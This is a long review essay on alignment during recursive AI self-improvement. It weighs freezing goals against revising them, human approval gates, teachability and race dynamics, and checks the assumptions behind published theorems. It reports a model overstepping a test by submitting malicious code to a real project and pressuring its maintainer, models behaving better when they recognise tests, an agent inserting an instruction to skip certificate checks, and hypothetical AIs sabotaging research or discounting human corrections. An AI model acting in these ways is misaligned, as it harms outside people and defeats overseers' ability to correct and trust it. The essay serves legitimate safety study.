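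The main weakness of this argument is that companies decide whether AI research continues. Salib predicts a plateau at human level only "if AIs have their way", and sets aside tool-like systems that improve AI without any model of their own goals. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't look like a plateau. In a small test described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it, and it readily did both. The new model was far too weak to threaten anything, though, so the test shows only that the AI could do the work and didn't object to it.

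An AI's reluctance to improve itself wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. Salib suggests that AIs could coordinate to corrupt data, add bugs or produce false results to stop people from building better AIs. An AI willing to do that to protect its goals would also be a poor choice for safety research.

### What a freeze would preserve

The simplest argument against freezing alignment is that current models still do things nobody would want to make permanent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious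 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

The institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that in replays, the model did not attack less often after learning that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So preserving a model's stated values would not have been enough to make its behaviour safe. Newer Claude models attacked less, which suggests that continued changes to alignment can help. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

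Safeguards can also become inadequate as a system gains abilities. Conitzer says that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and doubts that people had clearly anticipated them. One example is reasoning models that use their reasoning to bypass their own safety training after further training on harmless reasoning problems. A rule written to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers may not cover the actions an agent takes to reach a harmless answer.

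Allowing revisions is also risky, because a revision can corrupt good goals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent's first goals are seriously wrong. Freezing the goals keeps the chance at 20%. If people instead find and fix half of such errors at the start, the chance falls to 10%, but each of the next 20 rounds of revision might corrupt goals that were right. If the chance of corruption is 0.1% per round, the agent ends with bad goals about 12% of the time, which is better than a freeze. At 1% per round, the figure is about 26%, which is worse. The two policies are equally risky at about 0.6% per round. The choice therefore depends on how often people would catch bad goals and how often revisions would introduce them, and nobody has good estimates of either.

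### How well developers can establish present alignment

Before freezing a model's alignment, a developer has to know that it is good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, details of the training process and an assessment of the models themselves. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its safety case depends largely on there being no such misalignment.

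Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the argument "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

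The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change before publication. Their finding is still a strong reason not to treat a model's current alignment as known to be safe, because the company with the best access to the model couldn't make a convincing case that it was.

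A system that is safe only because its abilities are limited won't stay safe as it improves itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If a system gets better at research, the main reason for thinking it safe may disappear even if its goals and behaviour don't change.

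Experience with earlier models also becomes weaker evidence as systems change. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. Fixing the evaluator wouldn't solve this, because although a fixed benchmark makes scores comparable between versions, it also gives a self-improving system more time to learn the benchmark's weaknesses.

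### Slow change and stable endpoints

Some proposals let goals change but control how. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about its own goals. One kind steers the system towards a state in which it can keep modifying itself without changing its main goals. The other kind lets the goals evolve but limits how fast they change. Goertzel favours a mixture that shifts between the two depending on the situation.

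The first kind uses the contraction mapping theorem. If each possible set of goals is a point in space, and one round of revision multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some factor *c* below 1, then repeated revision converges to a single set of goals that further revision doesn't change. For example, if the first revision moves the goals by one unit and *c* is 0.9, later moves are at most 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, so the goals can never move more than ten units in total.

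The strongest objection to relying on the theorem is that, when revision is a contraction over the whole space, every starting point leads to the same endpoint. A system that starts with kind goals and one that starts with cruel goals end up with the same goals, because the revision rule determines them and the developers' original choice has no lasting effect. If revision is a contraction only within a limited region around good goals, and never leads out of it, a system that starts in that region also ends there. But developers would need to know where the region is before they started.

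Limiting how fast a system's goals change doesn't limit how far they can eventually move. Goals that move by 0.01 units a round will have moved ten units after 1,000 rounds if every step goes in the same direction. Slow change does give people time to notice and intervene, provided they can measure it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the distance between two sets of goals in a neural network, and the drift index in *SAHOO* compares only a model's responses.

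### Changes that need human permission

A more common proposal is to let only people approve changes to alignment. Pu and colleagues take this position on behavioural requirements, saying that any revision needs authorisation and an evaluation of how it affects safety and the people concerned. The agent could still change its tools and training freely, but only people would have the right to change its goals and evaluators.

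Changes that need permission are often hard to recognise. Pu and colleagues tested Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent that performs tasks and its own procedure for making modifications. They deliberately contaminated the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would normally reject. The modifying agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction had changed a security requirement, although it looked like a fix for failing tasks. A rule requiring approval only for changes to alignment would not have stopped it unless someone had recognised it as a change to alignment.

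Requiring approval for everything avoids that problem but creates too much work. If an agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewers need about 167 hours a day. They would probably start relying on the agent's own summaries. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for a still more capable successor.

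In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI specifically to do research with people, who would help choose problems, design benchmarks, run experiments and analyse errors rather than only approve finished proposals. People and AI would also develop values together, along with constitutions (written sets of principles for training a model). Alignment would change throughout, with people involved at every step.

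Weston and Foerster expect research done jointly by people and AI to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people who take part in the research can steer it. This is plausible while each side contributes something the other lacks. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they say that success would end in a superintelligence able to improve itself. Once people are the slowest part of the process, a company that removes them will move faster, but it will lose the human steering that was supposed to make the research safer.

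When people and an agent develop values together, it also becomes harder to say whose values they are. If the agent proposes a change to its constitution, writes the arguments for it and analyses the evidence, a person's approval is no longer an independent check. Developers could keep part of the process separate, for example by having people who haven't worked with the agent test the change. That would preserve some independence but reduce the close collaboration that the proposal is meant to achieve.

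### Protecting the ability to learn from correction

Human permission is useful only if the system responds when people tell it to change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* therefore proposes protecting a system's "teachability" while allowing its goals and behaviour to change. An agent is teachable if, after any series of self-modifications that its rules allow, it can still learn from new human information, such as a correction, a revised limit or a different goal.

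An agent can lose the capacity to be corrected without any urge to resist people. Suppose it learns from task rewards and human corrections, and can adjust the weight of each. If corrections tend to lower its rewards, reducing their weight may look like an improvement. If each modification halves that weight, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect after ten modifications. The agent may still pass every safety test, because the tests measure its current behavior and not how it would respond to later corrections.

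An agent can also lose concepts it needs by pruning internal features that don't help with its tasks. If it loses the features that represent consent or deception, it treats corrections about these concepts as isolated exceptions. An agent whose capacity has grown too much can fail in a similar way, by storing each correction as a special case.

The remedies add to existing safety tests. Developers could give copies of the old and new versions the same small set of corrections, check whether each version also changes its behaviour in related cases outside the set, and reject any update that makes the agent less responsive to correction. They could also set aside a "plasticity reserve", such as adjustable parameters that only corrective training may change, so that ordinary training can't use up the agent's capacity to learn. This idea draws on evidence that neural networks trained on one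 task after another can gradually lose their ability to learn. The claim that self-modifying agents would actively select for this loss is still a hypothesis, which the paper supports with a small synthetic study.

The strongest objection is that a teachable agent will also learn from bad teachers. If a developer can teach it to drop a dangerous tendency, a thief or a careless employee could teach it one. The definition covers an agent's ability to learn from human information, so it doesn't determine who should have the authority to correct the agent or what they should teach it. Developers would have to restrict access to the correction channel and prevent the agent from editing those restrictions, which leads back to the regress in which each gate needs another gate to guard it.

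Teachability also depends on someone noticing what needs correcting. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test won't get the corrections it needs. Even so, this proposal requires less prior knowledge than fixing goals, because developers don't have to know the right goals before self-improvement begins. It is also easier to test, since developers can check whether a correction changes later behaviour.

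### Using AI to improve alignment

All these proposals could fail if capabilities improve too quickly. Developers might slow capabilities down, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Developers might also speed up alignment by having AI systems do alignment research, so that each gain in research ability helps with both capabilities and alignment.

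Weston and Foerster argue that some safety failures come from too little ability, which is a reason for optimism. A model can't resist a trick it doesn't recognise, but a more capable model might recognise it. However, greater capability would help only with failures of understanding. In the UK test, Mythos 5 could often identify that an attack would be harmful, but carried it out anyway.

Alignment research is also harder to check than most engineering. An automated researcher that claims to have made a program faster can prove it by running the program. If it claims to have made a model more honest, the evidence is likely to include alignment benchmarks, but Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An automated researcher trying to improve a benchmark score could therefore produce many apparent successes without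 making anything safer. If it were misaligned, it could also pass its faults on to its successors.

Conitzer objects in particular to fully automating alignment work, which he calls "a contradiction in terms". If people hand all later alignment work to an AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and the combined system is either aligned by then or it isn't. An AI that could faithfully simulate people's judgements might be an exception, but nobody can build one yet. An imperfect simulation would be a learned model of people, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to get right.

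This objection still allows AI to help with alignment while people check the results and choose the direction, which Conitzer supports. An automated process would also be better than nothing if companies began recursive self-improvement anyway. But people would find it difficult to stay involved once the process became too fast or complicated for them to follow.

### No shared picture of the outcome

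Choosing between these proposals requires some idea of what the system will become. Conitzer argues that no clear framework for this exists. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity, and included ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

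Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so widely because people had different outcomes in mind. If self-improvement doesn't stall, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. It might instead produce AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can understand, or AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. In the last case, asking people for approval would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

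The proposals depend heavily on which of these happens. Strict limits on behaviour and better cybersecurity might be enough for a stronger version of today's AI. But if people can't understand the AI's choices, they can't meaningfully authorise changes or tell which corrections to make, so its goals would have to be good already. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a similar lack of agreement on policy, with broad support for a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

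A company that would rather wait for answers may feel unable to if it expects a rival to go ahead. Conitzer models this as a game between two players. Starting recursive self-improvement brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes an expected harm of *r* to both. The result depends on whether a second self-improvement process adds to the danger. It might double the expected harm or add nothing, for example if such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

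| Harm *r* | If the harms add up | If a second process adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both benefit | Both start, and both benefit |
| 3/4 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both benefit |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

Only the case where both players start and both lose is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, no matter what the other does. This case occurs when the harms add up and *r* is between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is 3/2 and a second process adds no harm, a player gains by starting only if the other has already started, so if each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to start.

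Conitzer compares this last case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one does, the other might as well do the same. They could both end up lighting candles out of habit, after years of using ones too small to start a fire. Under these payoffs, they could still agree to stop, but each would need to trust the other to keep the agreement.

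## What the results assume and who has checked them

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a gate can keep approving useful updates forever without approving an unsafe one. Moser and colleagues prove that every gate makes mistakes. Both can be true because the gate Scrivens describes makes mistakes only by rejecting good updates, though it rejects many of them.

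Other apparent conflicts have similar explanations. The results differ in what the system changes, what counts as failure and what they assume. The checks on them also vary widely.

| Result | What changes | Instability meant | Decisive assumption | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gradient direction | Weights, in one small step | Loss of one skill to another | The slopes are those of the true scores | Gordan's proof of 1873 |
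| Generator-verifier-updater inequality | Weights | A fall in one combined score | The verifier's bias is negligible | Derivation, with support from a related model |
| Growth threshold | The whole research process | Runaway growth | The strength of the feedback persists | Matching conditions from two teams |
| Capacity limit | One design part at a time | Loss of learnability | The data come from one unchanging source | Peer review of a corrected version |
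| Limit on classifier gates | Parameters | Any failure that counts as unsafe | Safe and unsafe updates can look the same | Two proofs by one author, and a similar result from Wu and colleagues |
| No sound and complete gate | Any part of a program | Any failure that lowers the true score | The score depends only on behaviour, however long it takes | Computer-checked proof |
| Self-evolution trilemma | Weights or memory | Alignment drift | Safe behaviour fades when samples lack it | Experiments with no comparison group |
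| Ceiling for frozen weights | Harness | None, but gains shrink | No harness can exceed the ceiling | A small test by the same team |

### Abilities, design parts and updates

Only Gordan's theorem and the growth models that give each ability its own equation treat abilities separately. The other results use a single number for quality or a single verdict on safety, so they can't show whether an agent got better at coding by getting worse at planning. The best evidence on such trade-offs comes from experiments that report each skill separately, such as the four-stage training by Zhu, Jin and colleagues.

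Wang and colleagues prove the capacity limit only for changes to one design part at a time. In their customer-service study, Zhang, Ren and colleagues changed two parts, the weights and the harness, but they tested whether the gains added up, not whether the agent stayed learnable.

The remaining limits on gates apply to any update. In an appendix, Moser and colleagues extend their limit to groups of agents in which a proposer writes updates, a reviewer judges them, and an orchestrator passes messages and installs the results. A single program can simulate the whole group, so the proof for single programs carries over. The only extra condition is that replacing the proposer can change the group's score from failure to success. Splitting a system into several agents therefore doesn't avoid the limit.

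### Conflicts that disappear

Zhu, Jin and colleagues raised four scores in a row by reinforcement learning. This does not conflict with a theorem about self-modification destroying learnability, because their network had a fixed size and therefore finite capacity. They also tested it on four particular kinds of problem, while the theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible source of data.

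The results also conflict on how much evidence a gate needs. Moser and colleagues show that a search with time limits and a finite list of proposals never returns a false improvement. Under the Two-Gate rule, a measured gain may have to exceed 20 percentage points before it counts. The search calculates a bounded score exactly, whereas the Two-Gate rule uses a sample to estimate performance on new tasks. If an agent stores the answers to a suite of 500 tests and its score rises from 450 to 500, the search correctly accepts the change, because its guarantee covers only those tests and not new ones.

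Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin show that gains must shrink towards zero, while the growth models allow progress to compound. Both can be true of the same agent, because the first result applies to a score with a maximum and the second to a scale without one. For example, if an agent's error rate starts at 40% and halves each round, its score rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, so each gain is half the last. But the number of tasks it completes per failure rises from 1.5 to 4, 9 and 19, more than doubling each round.

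The results on systems that train on their own output use conflicting definitions of success. Fu, Wang and colleagues prove that such a system can stabilise itself, meaning it becomes confident in the answers it favours. Wang, Li and colleagues, who proposed the trilemma, measure safety by how closely a system matches an ideal distribution of texts. If a model always refuses a request but settles on one of two equally good phrasings of the refusal, it has become stable by the first definition and less safe by the second.

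Wang and colleagues disagree with Wilson about whether a preference for simple predictors is enough protection. That disagreement doesn't disappear in this way, because the answer depends on what happens to real agents that add capacity over hundreds of rounds.

### A correction to the capacity theorem

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues stated as their main theorem that the agent would remain learnable if one finite number limited the capacity of every family of predictors it could adopt. The version they published in 2026 instead assumes a limit on the capacity of all these families combined.

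Three patches, A, B and C, are enough to show the difference. Suppose a cautious family contains every predictor that approves at most one patch, and a lenient family contains every predictor that rejects at most one. The predictors in each family can label the patches as follows, with Y for approval and N for rejection.

| Family | Possible labels for A, B and C | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | NNN, YNN, NYN, NNY | 1 |
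| Lenient | YYY, NYY, YNY, YYN | 1 |
| Both combined | All eight | 3 |

The cautious family can't approve two patches at once, and the lenient family can't reject two at once, so neither can produce every possible labeling of two patches. Together, the two families can produce every possible labeling of three.

Adding families can raise the combined capacity. A family with a single predictor has capacity 0, but eight such families together can label three patches in every possible way, and 1,024 can do the same for ten. Without a limit on the number of families, the combined capacity may be unbounded.

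An agent with that much choice can fit noise perfectly. Suppose it is given 10,000 patches labeled by coin flips and installs a table of exactly those labels. It gets every example right but half of all new patches wrong. Every family it could have adopted has capacity 0, so with constants set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the October theorem would have implied a gap of at most about 0.02 between measured and true error, when the real gap is 0.5.

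The mistake was in one line of the proof, which assumed that all the reachable families fit inside one larger family with the same capacity limit. Wang and colleagues had seen this danger, and in the same appendix they introduced a fixed reference family to avoid "pathologies from taking unions over arbitrarily many distinct classes". But they relied on the capacity gate to keep the agent inside that family, and the theorem was about agents without that gate.

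The October claim fails when different evidence leads the agent to different families, as it does with the tables. It is easy to believe because it holds in many natural cases. If an agent always follows the same path and every change only adds predictors, each family contains all the earlier ones. Labelling three patches in every possible way takes eight predictors, and the latest family that supplies any of them contains all eight. The combined capacity is therefore no larger than the largest capacity of any single family. Polynomials whose degree rises by one at a time are an example.

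The theorem was wrong in only one direction, the one about agents whose capacity stays small. The October version correctly concluded that if an agent can adopt families of ever larger capacity, the combined family contains them all and is unlearnable. It also reported an experiment in which a policy that let capacity grow freely ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a capped policy. The experiment illustrated the danger of growing capacity, so it couldn't have exposed the mistake.

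The correction also changed the practical advice. The October version recommended limiting a simple count, such as the number of weights in a network or the number of functions in a tool library. But an agent whose library never holds more than one function can still match any labels if it can choose a function of any length after seeing the data. The published version accepts a count only if it provably limits the capacity of everything the agent could choose, and it warns that a limit on each architecture isn't enough.

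Wang and colleagues published the corrected theorem in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviewed the paper on the public site OpenReview. The corrected version passed peer review, but that alone doesn't show whether a reviewer or the researchers themselves found the mistake.

### Other guarantees that became weaker

The published version also corrects the bound on training by small gradient steps. The proof measures how much a single training example matters by comparing two training runs that differ only in that example. At most steps both runs train on the same example, but the curvature of the loss can still push them further apart. The October proof counted this effect at only one step in *m*, where *m* is the number of training examples, while the published proof counts it at every step.

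With 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, the two bounds on the average gap between training error and true error are:

| Sum of step sizes | October bound | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 44 |

The October version suggested that the sum could safely grow with the square root of the number of examples, which would allow a sum of 100 here. The published bound for a sum of 100 is above 10⁴¹, which is too large to guarantee anything. Such training might still go well, but the proof can't rule out that it would go badly.

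The October version also guaranteed that an agent under the Two-Gate rule would end up close to the best predictor in the whole reference family. The published version compares the agent only with the best predictor in the family the agent ends up with.

The October version also claimed that a gate can make a dangerous agent learnable again. It did not require the gate to be protected, even though it was about agents that can modify their own rules for accepting changes. The published version adds that requirement.

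### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Checking the October theorem in Lean would probably have exposed its mistake. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and assumptions, so the researchers would have had to prove that the reachable families fit inside one family of the same capacity. Because that statement is false, they would have had to add it as an assumption, where readers could see it.

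Moser and colleagues provide Lean proofs of their three numbered theorems: the two impossibility results, for gates and for search programs, and the guarantee that holds again with time limits and a finite list of proposals. The paper doesn't list its other results as part of the formalisation, so readers have to check the written proofs of those themselves. They include the results on random gates, groups of agents and interactive environments, and the series of updates that raise the bounded score and lower the true one.

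Checking the proofs in Lean doesn't show whether their assumptions describe a real system. One assumption is that the score depends only on which output a program gives for each input. Two programs with the same outputs must then get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other takes a year. Most developers would prefer the faster program. The bounded score can be calculated because it counts only answers that arrive within a time limit, but this breaks the assumption. Whether the impossibility result matters for a coding agent therefore depends on whether its developers care about behaviour beyond any time limit they could set. They might, if they want software that never deletes a user's files.

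The theorem also requires that at least one possible agent be better than another. This can fail when a system has several abilities. Suppose an improvement must raise coding or planning and lower neither, and every possible agent is good at exactly one of them. Then no agent is an improvement on any other, so a gate that rejects everything is both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, which is reasonable for real agents because some changes, such as fixing a crash, help with everything.

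A person also has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. If someone defined "improvement" wrongly, Lean could confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Other checks on the theorems

Scrivens proves the limit on classifier gates once with Hölder's inequality and once with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best possible test between two alternatives. In one example, the second proof gives a bound that is 13% tighter. Having two proofs makes an algebra mistake less likely, but both are by Scrivens and assume the same overlap between safe and unsafe updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues found a similar limit under a stronger condition, which is more independent support.

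The theorem also assumes that the mix of proposals never changes, although a self-improving system is likely to propose different updates as it changes. Scrivens gives two conditions under which the limit is supposed to hold despite such changes. As before, *w* is how often safe proposals look like a given update, divided by how often unsafe ones do. For some α above 1, the average of *w*^α over unsafe proposals must stay below a fixed number, and the permitted risk must fall as 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* greater than α.

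An example with α = 1.5 and *p* = 2 shows that these two conditions aren't enough. Suppose that at the *n*th proposal, 1/*n*² of unsafe proposals and 1/*n*^(2/3) of safe ones share a distinctive appearance. At the thousandth proposal, that is one unsafe proposal in a million and 1% of safe ones, so *w* is 10,000. This appearance adds 10,000^1.5/1,000,000 = 1 to the average, as it does at every step. All other appearances together add at most 1, so the average never exceeds 2.

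A gate that accepts only updates with the distinctive appearance has a finite total risk. The sum of 1/*n*^(2/3) is infinite, so the expected number of accepted safe updates is also infinite, and the gate meets both requirements. The argument from Hölder's inequality does work when *p* is greater than α/(α − 1), which is 3 in this example.

For systems that change, Scrivens recommends a different result, the limit of about 87 safe updates accepted out of a million proposals. This limit holds even if the proposals change, but only while the separation between safe and unsafe updates stays at or below the assumed value of 1. Scrivens also restricts the theory to parameters that vary continuously, so it may not apply directly to models whose weights are rounded to a few possible values.

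Outside evidence supports a weaker claim than the original trilemma. Shao and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) found that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had learned from its own work. This shows that drift can happen, but not that it must happen in every isolated system. Chen, Feng and colleagues likewise treat the trilemma as a design guide rather than a universal law.

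Python experiments by Rad, Filom and colleagues give the generator-verifier-updater model some indirect support, because the results agreed with their own formula for noisy verifiers. They tested neither Chojecki's formula, which also depends on the step size and the curvature of the score, nor the claim that an agent can improve across every family of tasks.

Ye, Li and colleagues re-ran other researchers' note-taking agents but did not check theorems. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a summary of their study, attributes much of the originally reported gain to the default task order, which had acted as a hidden curriculum.
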